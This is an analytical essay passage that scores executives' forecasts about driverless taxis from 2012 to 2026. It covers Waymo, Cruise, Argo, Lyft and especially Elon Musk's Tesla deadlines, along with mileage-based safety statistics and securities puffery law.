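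The next spring Waymo ordered electric Jaguars. Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018) said that it would add up to 20,000 of them "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips on a typical day. The joint announcement from Jaguar Land Rover (2018) described the million trips only as "potential" and said the 20,000 cars would be built in the first two years of production, which ran from 2020 to 2022. Route Fifty (2018) turned this into an estimate that the fleet could make a million trips a day in 2020, before Jaguar could have built most of the cars. It also questioned whether one car could make so many trips. Each of the 20,000 cars would have to make 50 trips a day, or one every 29 minutes around the clock.

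In October 2021, two years after its first deadline, GM (2021) made the last and largest revenue claim, telling investors that Cruise had the "potential" to bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. Ammann, who by then ran Cruise, showed a chart on which its fleet reached a million or more vehicles by 2030, according to RTTNews' *General Motors' Cruise To Launch 1 Mln Self-driving Cars By 2030* (2021). The two figures imply revenue of about $137 per car per day, which is modest for a taxi, but the fleet size was implausible because Cruise was not yet charging for driverless rides.

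| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, Google, 2012 | "count on one hand the number of years" before people experience it | September 2017 | First member of the public rode alone in 2015 | Met, for very few people |
| Brin, Google, 2012 | Commercially available within a decade (reported, not quoted) | September 2022 | Paid public service near Phoenix from October 2020 | Met, in one area |
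| Ghosn, Nissan, 2013 | "ready to introduce a new ground-breaking technology, Autonomous Drive, by 2020" | 2020 | Supervised highway system in 2019 | Partly met at Level 2; missed for people who cannot drive |
| Urmson, Google, 2015 | "committed to making sure that doesn't happen" (his son's licence) | About end of 2019 | Driverless rides only for testers near Phoenix | Missed (a goal) |
| Fields, Ford, 2016 | "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation in 2021" | 2021 | Never entered service | Missed |
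| Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | "a fully autonomous fleet of cars will provide the majority of Lyft rides" | September 2021 | Human drivers still gave nearly all rides | Missed |
| Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | "private car ownership will all but end in major U.S. cities" | 2025 | Did not happen | Missed |
| Ammann, GM, 2017 | "ready to deploy this technology, in large scale, in the most complex environments" | 2019 | Small paid service in San Francisco from June 2022 | Missed |
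| Waymo, 2018 | "up to 20,000 I-PACEs to Waymo's fleet in the next few years" | About 2022 | About 4,000 cars of all models in October 2026 | Missed |
| GM, 2021 | "potential to deliver $50 billion in revenue annually by the end of the decade" | 2030 | GM stopped funding the service in 2024 | Abandoned |

Brin's two claims held up best, but they were also the least demanding. He promised that the technology would exist and that somebody could buy it, without saying how many people would. Most of the others promised a large fleet or a large share of all rides, usually within five years. Some promises were also worded loosely. "Up to 20,000" is literally true of any smaller number, and "potential" commits GM to nothing, but both companies published the figures so that people would plan around them.

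### Why good demonstrations misled people

A car that makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles will finish a 10-mile demonstration without one about 99 times in 100. A journalist or investor who takes the ride therefore learns almost nothing about whether the rate is one mistake in 1,000 miles or one in a million, a difference that determines whether the company has a viable business. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), an analysis of filings with the state regulator. At one dangerous mistake per 1,000 miles, they would have made about 360 a day.

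Brin understood this in 2012. He said that Google's cars had gone only about 50,000 miles without a human having to step in for safety, and that this was "not good enough". A little statistics shows how far from enough it was. If mistakes happen at random at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. So after n clean miles, one can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below 3 in n. For 50,000 miles that is one mistake per 17,000 miles. Urmson put the human rate at about one accident-causing mistake per 100,000 miles, so Google's record could not rule out a car six times worse than a person. (The comparison is rough, because not every intervention prevents a crash.)

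Deaths are much rarer, so the same calculation gives a much larger answer. Urmson said 33,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, which makes about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a company would need about 270 million miles (3 ÷ 0.000000011) without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take more than 12 years to drive that far. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 430 million miles. Engineers also keep changing the software, and how far the old miles count as evidence about the new version is a matter of judgement.

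No company could do this before launch, so they all had to rely on other evidence, including simulation. Google was already simulating three million miles of driving a day in 2015. Simulators are better for replaying situations that engineers have recorded or imagined than for testing ones they haven't. Urmson showed his audience an example of an unforeseen situation from a few months earlier in Mountain View, when Google's cars came across a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles on the road. The car slowed down and coped. Any one event like this is very rare, but there are so many possible kinds that a large fleet encounters new ones all the time.

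Progress on the common problems was quick, and this probably misled the engineers as well as the audience. In 2012 Google's software still needed the driver to take over in construction zones. By 2015 Urmson could show a car steering around the cones and recognising school buses and a police officer's hand signals. Extrapolating from that pace made driverless cars look close. But reliability gets harder to improve as it rises, because the failures engineers learn from become rarer. A fleet that fails once every 1,000 miles produces 50 failures in 50,000 miles. Once it fails only every 100,000 miles, it has to drive 5 million miles to produce another 50.

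Demonstrations also hide the work needed to run the service in each new place. Google's car located itself by matching its sensor data to an existing map, so the company had to map each area before operating there. The cars also need people on call. Waymo's remote staff, who advise a car when its software is uncertain what to do, helped its California cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles. According to Hubbard's figures, the rate was the same in the previous quarter, so the work grows with mileage.

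Companies also need permission in each place they operate. In California, one agency licenses the vehicles and another decides whether a company may charge passengers. The 2012 law required the first agency to have its rules in place by January 2015, but the rules for cars with no driver did not take effect until 2018. Regulators therefore caused some of the delay in California, but regulation cannot explain most of it, because Waymo took until 2020 to open a driverless service to the public in Arizona, which had very few restrictions.

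Google and Ford both decided not to sell a partly automated car and improve it over the years, because people stop paying attention as the car gets better. In Google's 2013 trial, an employee who had promised to watch the road turned around at 65 miles an hour to get a laptop and a charging cable out of his bag. Tesla took the gradual route. The companies that went straight for Level 4 had a sound safety argument, but they could earn almost nothing until the car could drive alone. This made missed deadlines harder to survive, because the companies depended on investors to keep funding them.

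### Uber, Lyft, Ford and Cruise

In 2017, Uber agreed to buy up to 24,000 Volvos between 2019 and 2021 for a driverless fleet. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee at the wheel had been looking at a phone, but federal investigators also found that Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. In December 2020, Uber agreed to transfer its driverless car unit to Aurora, a start-up that Chris Urmson had co-founded after leaving Google. Uber received Aurora shares in exchange and invested $400 million in the company as part of the deal.

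Lyft sold its self-driving unit, Level 5, to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million in April 2021, five months before Zimmer's deadline. Lyft now relies on other companies' driverless cars.

Ford had put its driverless work into Argo AI, a Pittsburgh start-up that Volkswagen later joined as an investor. Argo closed in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's management said then that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off. Argo had met a capability claim earlier that year, when it started running cars with nobody at the wheel in Miami and Austin, but it had no way to turn that capability into a business before its owners lost patience.

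Cruise got further than the other companies that failed. It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, about two and a half years after GM's deadline, and in August 2023 California allowed it to charge at all hours across the city. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

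The mileage calculations concern events like this one. Pulling over after a minor collision is a sensible rule, and it had presumably worked in tests that didn't involve a person under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the dragging, according to a headline linked from AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024).

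GM ended its funding of Cruise's robotaxi work on 10 December 2024, which it expected to save more than $1 billion a year (GM, 2024). It cited the time and money needed to expand and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and did not mention the crash. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* attributes slow progress to both "regulatory red tape" and the crash, and reports that GM had paid $581 million for control of Cruise. In all, GM had spent nearly $10 billion, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*.

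GM's explanation is probably true but incomplete, since Waymo was growing while Cruise's cars were off the road. Cruise had stopped operating because one of its cars had dragged a person and its staff had not been honest with the authorities, so regulation is a poor excuse. The deadline for the $50 billion is still four years away, but GM has dismantled the business that was supposed to earn it.

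Zoox, which is designing a robotaxi with no steering wheel, once aimed to launch in 2020 but instead sold itself to Amazon that year. It opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, about five years late. Amazon's willingness to pay for those extra years seems to have mattered at least as much to Zoox's survival as anything about the car, and the same is true of Waymo and its owner.

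### Waymo's late success

According to Hubbard, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. This was its highest monthly total in the state and 50 percent more than in September 2025. These counts, which were reported to a regulator, show that driverless taxis work as a product in the places where Waymo runs them.

Waymo's rides are still a small fraction of the million a day it projected in 2018. California alone accounts for 5 percent of that number. National figures are less certain, because Waymo does not say how many cars it has in each city. A national total of 500,000 rides a week, which is plausible given the California count, would be about 71,000 a day, or 7 percent. Herger asks in a headline whether the true figure might be 4 million a month, which would be 13 percent. Waymo was probably providing between 5 and 13 percent of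 the projected trips four years after Jaguar was due to deliver the last of the cars.

Growth has also been uneven. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. Its California rides fell 3 percent from the second quarter to the third, while its mileage rose 18 percent, mostly because the cars drove more miles without riders. Those miles rose from 41.1 percent of the total to 47.9 percent. The filings do not show why, but Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been preparing new areas, or that the return to freeways may have left cars badly distributed.

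Waymo's safety record is good, though the best evidence comes from the company itself. In 2025 its researchers published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January of that year. They compared the cars' crash rates with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, based on police crash reports and mileage estimates. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse, and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians.

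The choice of benchmark is unlikely to explain differences that large, even in a study written by company employees. But the study covers only about a fifth of the 270 million miles needed to learn much about deaths, and serious injuries are rare enough that the 85 percent figure could be far off. The fleet also drives nearly half its miles with nobody inside to hurt, so it would injure fewer people per mile than equally skilled human drivers. Empty cars cannot explain the result for pedestrians, which is one reason to give that figure more weight.

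The newer California data also show Waymo improving. It reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second. The third-quarter rate, 6.0 per million miles, was the lowest in the seven quarters that the regulator has published in this format. The count includes any contact, however slight, and there is no matching count for human drivers, so it can't be used to compare Waymo with them.

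Waymo executives have spoken of providing a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. California supplied about 357,000 a week in September, so other states would have to supply nearly twice as many. In October 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that the company had 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, using part of the $5 billion it had just borrowed. Waymo reportedly also wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which meant doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

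If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars at the end of 2027, it will have the fleet it announced in 2018 about five years late, a slip factor of about two. It would probably still fall short of the million daily trips. Dividing the California rides by the whole national fleet gives a minimum of 13 trips per car per day in the autumn of 2026, and Herger's figure gives perhaps 33. At those rates, 20,000 cars would make about 260,000 to 670,000 trips a day.

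## Tesla's self-driving deadlines, 2013 to 2026

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has set deadlines for driverless cars since 2013, probably more than any other executive. Tesla, unlike Google and Ford, has sold partly automated cars since 2015, and Musk has repeatedly told their owners that a software update would soon let the cars drive with nobody watching the road. As of early December 2026, Tesla had not released that update, although it was running a small robotaxi service on the same technology.

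### The list of predictions

Volunteers keep a public online list of Musk's dated predictions about self-driving Teslas. The 13 October 2026 copy lists 37 predictions, made between September 2013 and January 2026. The volunteers judged that he missed 28, partly met four and met two. The other three are due at the end of 2026. A recount gives the same totals.

Two of the volunteers' marks need changing. In October 2024 Musk said Tesla expected to be producing the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, in 2026. He met this prediction, since Cybercabs have carried passengers in Austin without human supervision since September. The volunteers marked it partly met because they regard the car as only partly automated. An entry from January 2024 shouldn't count because it is about whether rival carmakers would see the point of licensing Tesla's software, not about driving.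 With those corrections, he missed 27 of 33 resolved predictions, or 82 percent, the same rate as before.

| Date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2013 | "We should be able to do 90 percent of miles driven" autonomously | Sep 2016 | By the deadline, Autopilot helped on highways while the driver watched | Missed |
| Oct 2014 | "go to sleep and wake up at your destination" | 2023 | Owners must still watch the road | Missed |
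| Dec 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | Dec 2017 | Driverless only in parts of eight areas | Missed |
| Oct 2016 | Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" (a goal) | Dec 2017 | No such drive by the deadline | Missed |
| Apr 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | Dec 2020 | None by the deadline | Missed |
| Jul 2020 | "the basic functionality for level five autonomy complete this year" | Dec 2020 | Customers' software remains at Level 2 | Missed |
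| Jul 2023 | "better than human by the end of this year" | Dec 2023 | Drivers still had to supervise | Missed |
| Jan 2025 | "launching unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin in June" | Jun 2025 | Launched on 22 June with a monitor in each car | Partly met |
| Apr 2025 | "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously in the second half of next year" | Dec 2026 | Roughly 1,300 robotaxis | Heading for a miss |
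| Jul 2025 | Ride-hailing for "probably half the population of the U.S." (a goal) | Dec 2025 | Two areas, with an employee in every car | Missed |
| Jan 2026 | Cybercab: "We expect to start production in April" | Apr 2026 | Production started, very slowly | Met |

Musk will almost certainly also miss his three open predictions. One is the April 2025 claim about millions of cars. The others are that driverless Teslas would reach dozens of major cities and between a quarter and half of the United States by the end of 2026, and that owners could add their own cars to the robotaxi fleet in 2026. Tesla has already moved the date for owners' cars to 2027.

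The list of Musk's forecasts is incomplete. It omits his October 2025 prediction, reported in Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost*, that Tesla would run robotaxis in "about eight to 10 metro areas" by the end of the year, a target it missed. It also omits his remark to shareholders the following month, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD May Roll Out In China Next Year* (2025), that unsupervised driving was "a few months away". A few robotaxis in Austin began driving unsupervised in January 2026, but customers' cars did not. Volunteers also seem more likely to record a bold promise than a dull one that Tesla kept.

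About half of the 37 entries make the same forecast, that a Tesla will soon drive itself without help, and four more concern a car crossing the country alone. If Musk underestimated in 2015 how much work remained, that error alone was enough to make most of his later forecasts wrong. The 28 misses are therefore much weaker evidence about his judgement than 28 misses on unrelated subjects would be.

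Missing deadlines didn't make Musk more cautious. In October 2014 he predicted that within nine years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove. By December 2015 he was predicting complete autonomy within two years, and from 2019 onwards he usually said it would arrive by the end of the year. In June 2016 he called autonomous driving "a basically solved problem". At Davos in January 2026 he called it "essentially a solved problem", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Says Self-Driving Cars Is ‘Essentially Solved’ In US* (2026).

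Musk's confidence varied. In February 2019 he said that Tesla would finish the features for full self-driving that year, and added, "That is not a question mark." In July 2023 he qualified another forecast by saying, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time." Both forecasts failed, but the first counts more heavily against him under the scoring rules.

The promises Musk kept were ones whose dates Tesla could more or less choose. In June 2025 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home on 28 June, and a Model Y made the trip of about 15 miles. In January 2026 he said that Cybercab production would start in April, and it did. Tesla needed only one good journey for the first and a handful of cars for the second. Most of his failed predictions required software that almost never makes a serious mistake, and nobody can schedule when that will be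 ready. He missed even short deadlines for it, such as the "six months at the outside" he gave the coast-to-coast drive in February 2018.

### Two slip factors

Musk told Fortune on 21 December 2015 that Tesla would have complete autonomy in approximately two years. On 22 January 2026, 10.1 years later, he said that some Austin robotaxis had started carrying passengers with no safety monitor, according to The Straits Times' *Musk expects Europe, China to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving system soon* (2026). The slip factor, or elapsed time divided by predicted time, is about 5.

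On 22 April 2019, at Tesla's Autonomy Day for investors, Musk said that the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure". Read most generously, that meant the end of 2020, 1.7 years away. January 2026 was 6.75 years away, so the slip factor, the elapsed time divided by the promised time, is about 4. In the same statement he also said "maybe a year and three months", which would make the factor 5.4.

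Both figures are lower bounds, because what happened in January 2026 fell short of what Musk had promised. Complete autonomy means that a car can drive itself wherever a person could, but the Austin cars stayed inside part of one city. Musk had also promised a million robotaxis, and on 21 October 2026 Texas had authorised 811 driverless Teslas, or 0.08 percent of that number. Both figures rise every month that these promises remain unmet. If Teslas can drive themselves everywhere by the end of 2027, Musk's latest date, the factor for the 2015 claim will be 6.

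Slip factors also depend heavily on which prediction is used. Measured to the same day in January 2026, Musk's October 2014 forecast of 2023 has a slip factor of only 1.2, while his July 2020 claim about Level 5 has one of about 12, although both concern the same technology. The factor grew because he shortened his estimates faster than the remaining work shrank.

The delay is easier to measure for Musk's October 2025 forecast of eight to ten metropolitan areas, because Tesla has since reached eight. He had forecast that it would take about ten weeks. Tesla opened San Antonio, its eighth area without monitors, on 9 November 2026, nearly 55 weeks after the forecast, for a slip factor of about 5.5. (Tesla counts Dallas and Fort Worth separately. Counting them as one area still gives eight if the San Francisco Bay Area is included, though a driver sits in every car there.) Amazon's drones and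 Waymo's fleet have slip factors of about two.

### The technical bet

Tesla's robotaxis rely on eight cameras and software, while Waymo's cars also carry lidar, which measures distance by timing pulses of laser light. People drive mostly by sight, so cameras ought to be enough if the software is good enough, and they are cheap enough to put in every car Tesla sells. Critics quoted in Rhein-Zeitung's *Musk* (2026), a German news-agency report, say that cameras alone are unreliable in poor visibility. Cameras don't measure distance, so the software has to work it out from the images, and glare or fog can spoil the view from several cameras at once. Lidar supplies its own light and tends to fail in different conditions, so it is a useful check on the cameras.

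Tesla's engineers train a neural network on recordings of driving until it can turn video into steering, braking and acceleration, rather than writing a rule for each kind of obstacle. A network that has learned to drive in general shouldn't need a detailed map of each city. Before the Austin launch, Musk called the technology "a general solution that works anywhere", according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). The software gets its practice from customers, who had driven more than six billion miles with the supervised version by October 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

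Six billion miles is far more than the 270 million a company would need to show that its cars kill no more people than human drivers do, but a person was watching the road for nearly all of those six billion. The data show how the car and an attentive driver perform together, and when the driver took over. They can't directly show how many of those takeovers prevented a crash, which engineers have to estimate before they can remove the driver.

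The riskiest part of Tesla's bet on self-driving was selling it in advance. In October 2016 the company said that all its new cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. Buyers could pay for software called Full Self-Driving, or FSD, before it could drive a car by itself. Tesla thus committed itself to a particular set of cameras and class of computer before anyone knew how large a neural network safe driving would require.

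The losers so far are the owners of cars with Tesla's Hardware 3 (HW3) computer. In October 2025 Tesla was still promising them "V14 Lite", a cut-down version of its newest software, in 2026. In April 2026 Musk admitted that HW3 would never run FSD without supervision, and he offered owners who had bought the software a discounted trade-in, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). Less than a month earlier, Tesla had stopped letting owners transfer the software to a new car for free. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, an owner asked whether Tesla would allow transfers again and add a discount for the wait. Musk said "Yes" but did not specify the amount, a start date or eligibility rules.

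He also blamed the failure on HW3's effective memory bandwidth, which is about one-eighth of its successor's because of what he said was a flaw in a part of the chip that another company had designed. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can fetch stored numbers. A neural network is made of such numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted in training, and the computer has to run through them again for each new set of images. With an eighth of the bandwidth, a computer can run the same network roughly an eighth as often, or run one an eighth of the size at the same rate. The networks also keep growing, and Tesla's latest version has about ten times as many parameters as earlier ones, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

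Musk said the gap was "only supposed to be a 3x difference", so even by his account Tesla planned for the newer computer to be much more capable. Tesla turned out to need that extra capacity, which means the 2016 statement was a guess about the future presented as a fact about the car. The flaw in the chip may explain why HW3 fell so far short, but not why Tesla sold the hardware as sufficient before it had software to test on it.

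### The robotaxi service

In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla would start a paid ride service in Austin that June, using the unsupervised version of FSD with nobody behind the wheel. Tesla also planned to release that software in California and other parts of the country before the end of the year. Engadget's *Elon Musk says Tesla will launch a robotaxi service in Austin* (2025) advised readers to be very skeptical of that plan. The Austin service began on schedule on 22 June, with 10 to 12 cars carrying invited passengers. Nobody sat behind the wheel, but a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat with a button that could stop the car. The launch therefore fulfilled Musk's promise of an empty driver's seat but not his harder promise of unsupervised driving.

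A month later Musk said the network would grow at a "hyper-exponential rate" and reach half the American population by the end of the year. Tesla was still putting an employee in every car when the year ended.

In January 2026 Tesla began removing the monitors and told investors that it would enter seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June. It met that deadline in two, Dallas and Houston, where unsupervised rides began in April, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). Miami, Orlando and Tampa followed in July. By early December Tesla had still not launched in Phoenix or Las Vegas.

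Tesla's rollout sped up in the autumn. Cybercabs began carrying the public in Austin on 3 September, and Tesla said its Cybercab fleet there had grown from fewer than 40 to more than 300 in about a month, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026). Texas had authorised 811 vehicles by 21 October, 449 Cybercabs and 362 Model Ys, according to state records cited in MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026). Authorised cars aren't necessarily on the road, and a page on Tesla's site listed 739 active vehicles in the state. Service began in Fort Worth and San Antonio in November, so Tesla was operating without monitors in eight metropolitan areas, all in Texas and Florida. By December, an independent tracker that relies partly on users' reports put the whole fleet at more than 1,300,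 according to UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles*.

Tesla's service covers only parts of the eight metropolitan areas, and in October its cars mainly used slower roads and mostly avoided highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (2026). Reuters reporters who tried the service in Dallas and Houston in the spring found long waits. The service is still far smaller than Waymo's, which provides more than 500,000 rides a week.

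### Miles and safety

In late October, some outlets reported that Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision, while others reported 3.3 million. Both figures come from Tesla, and they differ mostly because they cover different periods. The lower figure runs to the end of September. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports that Tesla's online safety report gives 3.1 million miles for 22 January to 18 October, and that a live counter on the same page had reached 3.3 million a few days later. The safety report's figures for six cities add up to 3.11 million, with Austin accounting for 68 percent, so 3.1 million is the best figure for mid-October.

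Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile on 3 September, so it drove about 37,000 unsupervised miles a day for the rest of that month and roughly 60,000 a day in the first half of October. That growth is plausible because Tesla was adding Cybercabs quickly.

In December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles. UA.News pointed out that Tesla hadn't said whether this included supervised rides or testing. Sina Auto's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the shareholder meeting, described all 10 million as driverless. To reach that total from 18 October, the fleet would have needed to drive about 150,000 miles a day, or around 115 for each of 1,300 cars. Tesla had moved to round-the-clock service in November, so all the miles could have been driverless.

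Tesla reports no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in the 3.1 million miles. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag deployments and slightly more than 0.5 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance. If crashes happen at random, the formula from the section on driverless cars puts the chance of human drivers having no injury crashes at e^(−9.1), or about one in 9,000. The chance of no airbag deployments is about one in 60. The chance of no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists is better than even, so Tesla's clean record there is almost no evidence yet that its cars are safer than human drivers.

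The injury result is good evidence if the benchmark is fair, but Tesla chose the benchmark. If human drivers on these streets, at these speeds, had only a third of the injury crashes Tesla assumes, a fleet no safer than people would be expected to have about three, and would still have no injury crashes one time in 20. The result would then be much weaker evidence, though it would still be some evidence. There is no useful evidence on deaths, since even 10 million miles is less than 4 percent of the 270 million needed.

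The road-safety regulator NHTSA is looking into reports that the robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, although none involved a collision or an injury. It is also examining whether the Cybercab is legal. American rules require a foot-operated brake pedal, and a manufacturer can get an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles. Instead of applying for one, Tesla certified the car as compliant itself, which American law allows but regulators can challenge.

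Musk has made many of his dates conditional on regulatory approval, so scoring them depends partly on whether regulators or the technology caused the delays. Most of the evidence points to the technology. On the October 2026 earnings call, Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, acknowledged that the main obstacles to expansion were still technological and said they might become mainly regulatory in the first or second quarter of 2027, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). In July, Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, had said the company wanted to sort out "different kinks" in both software and operations in a small fleet first.

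Tesla has to keep a driver in every car in California, although Waymo runs cars without drivers under the same state's rules. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026) attributes Tesla's position to its reluctance to hand its data to the state regulator. If that is right, Tesla could have sought permission and chose not to. Taneja's caution about fleet size is reasonable, because expanding too quickly could hurt people, but it contradicts the timetable Musk had given a year earlier.

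### The new dates

On the October call, a shareholder asked when unsupervised FSD would reach customers' cars. Elluswamy said around the second quarter of 2027. Dow (2026) observed in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that Tesla's usual answer, given every year for a decade, was "end of next year".

Tesla has narrowed its promise as well as delayed it. In July 2025 Musk told investors that owners would have FSD for "unsupervised personal use by the end of this year in certain geographies". Under the new plan, an owner can hand the car to Tesla's robotaxi network, and it will drive without supervision only inside the zones where that network operates. This is a modest version of SAE Level 4. The plan, set for the second quarter of 2027, does not include the Level 5 car Tesla had promised, which would take its owner anywhere while he slept. If Tesla meets that date,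 the smaller version will have taken at least 20 months instead of the roughly five Musk had allowed, a slip factor of about 4.

Other statements from the same weeks varied in optimism. Elluswamy said that Tesla saw a clear path to millions of vehicles in the coming months wherever it had permission to operate. On the same call, Musk was more cautious about the financial effect, saying that robotaxis would not significantly affect that quarter's results but would become noticeable in the second quarter of 2027 and matter a great deal in the second half. On 16 November he told an Uber driver on X that trials with owners' cars "may start" in December "if things [go] well", a reply that IBTimes UK's *'Coming Soon'* (2026) treated as a possibility and not a launch date. At the shareholder meeting two and a half weeks later, he described the plan again without giving a date.

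He gave another date at that meeting, saying he would be shocked if the software did not work everywhere in the world in 2027, though he acknowledged that regulators would decide where people could use it. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026) gives the same account in English.

This is a claim about what the cars can do, but it has an escape clause, because nobody can check it in a country that forbids unsupervised driving. Texas is a fair place to test it because the state already allows driverless Teslas. If an owner there can sleep in the back of an ordinary Tesla while it drives across the state at the end of 2027, Musk will have been right about the substance, even if Germany hasn't approved the system. He will have been wrong if the car still has to stay inside a robotaxi zone.

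Tesla has also set a much closer deadline. Lars Moravy, its vice president of vehicle engineering, said in October that the company was trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026. Dow asked what a private buyer would do with a car that has no steering wheel when Tesla hasn't released the software to drive it. In December, Musk expected to sell a few that month. He said Tesla was being cautious because it still needed tools to help an owner recover a car that got stuck.

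### Late, but not never

Musk and his supporters usually respond to lists like the one above by saying that Tesla delivers late what others had thought impossible. Musk himself acknowledged the lateness in October 2024, saying, "I tend to be a little optimistic with time frames."

Musk's critics usually give Tesla's progress too little credit. Many engineers at rival companies thought that a car couldn't drive itself safely on cameras alone. As of late 2026, Tesla cars without lidar, some of them without a steering wheel, carry paying passengers in eight metropolitan areas with no supervisor inside. If the safety record holds up, those engineers will have been wrong, and Tesla's cheaper sensors could let it grow faster than Waymo. Anyone who concluded from the missed deadlines in 2019 that Tesla's approach would never work was too pessimistic.

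But others had not thought driverless taxis impossible. Waymo opened a paid service to the public in October 2020, more than five years before Tesla took the monitors out. Tesla may have defied expectations by doing it more cheaply. It hasn't yet delivered what it sold to most of its customers, a private car that drives itself anywhere.

The reply also treats lateness as merely embarrassing, though some customers had money at stake. Anyone who bought an HW3 car with FSD in 2019, expecting it to earn money as a robotaxi the following year, has a seven-year-old car that will never do so, which makes the promise to that buyer broken rather than late.

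### Puffery and the law

In February 2023 investors sued Tesla for securities fraud, alleging that Musk had misled them about the timeline for self-driving. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were corporate puffery. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the investors could file an amended complaint.

In American law, puffery is optimism too vague for a reasonable investor or buyer to rely on. An executive's statement that the future is bright can't be the basis of a fraud claim, because nobody can show that it was false. The term fits "I feel very confident" well enough, but it is an odd fit for a forecast of "over a million robotaxis" by the end of the next year, which has a number and a date that can be checked.

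The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 separately protects specific forecasts. Investors generally can't win a private suit over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. This is why Tesla's head of investor relations opens earnings calls by saying that executives will "make forward-looking statements" and that results "could differ materially". The wording is identical in EVwire's *Tesla TSLA Q1 2026 earnings call full transcript* (2026) and in AllMind AI's transcript of the next quarter's call (2026).

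A court applying these rules does not have to decide whether a forecast was reasonable, so the dismissal doesn't show that Musk's dates were reasonable or that he believed them. His record may help him in such cases, because making the same mistake in public for ten years looks more like optimism than dishonesty. Investors would need evidence of what he privately thought.

The market's response to Tesla is hard to reconcile with the legal assumption that investors ignore this kind of talk. Tesla's shares closed up 4.2 percent on the day in January 2026 when posts about rides without monitors spread online. In October the company was worth roughly $1.4 trillion, which Reuters attributed partly to hopes for self-driving software and robotaxis.

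The 1995 act covers forecasts made to investors. It doesn't protect false statements about the present, such as a claim that a car already has all the hardware it needs, and it doesn't govern advertising to car buyers. In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case accusing Tesla of using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" in advertising that misled people about what the cars could do. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's ruling against Tesla. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department instead gave Tesla time to change its marketing, and in February 2026 it accepted the changes and dropped the threat of suspension.

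Tesla now sells the American software as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In Europe it agreed to call it Tesla Assisted Driving.

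## The forecast that AI would replace radiologists, 2012 to 2026
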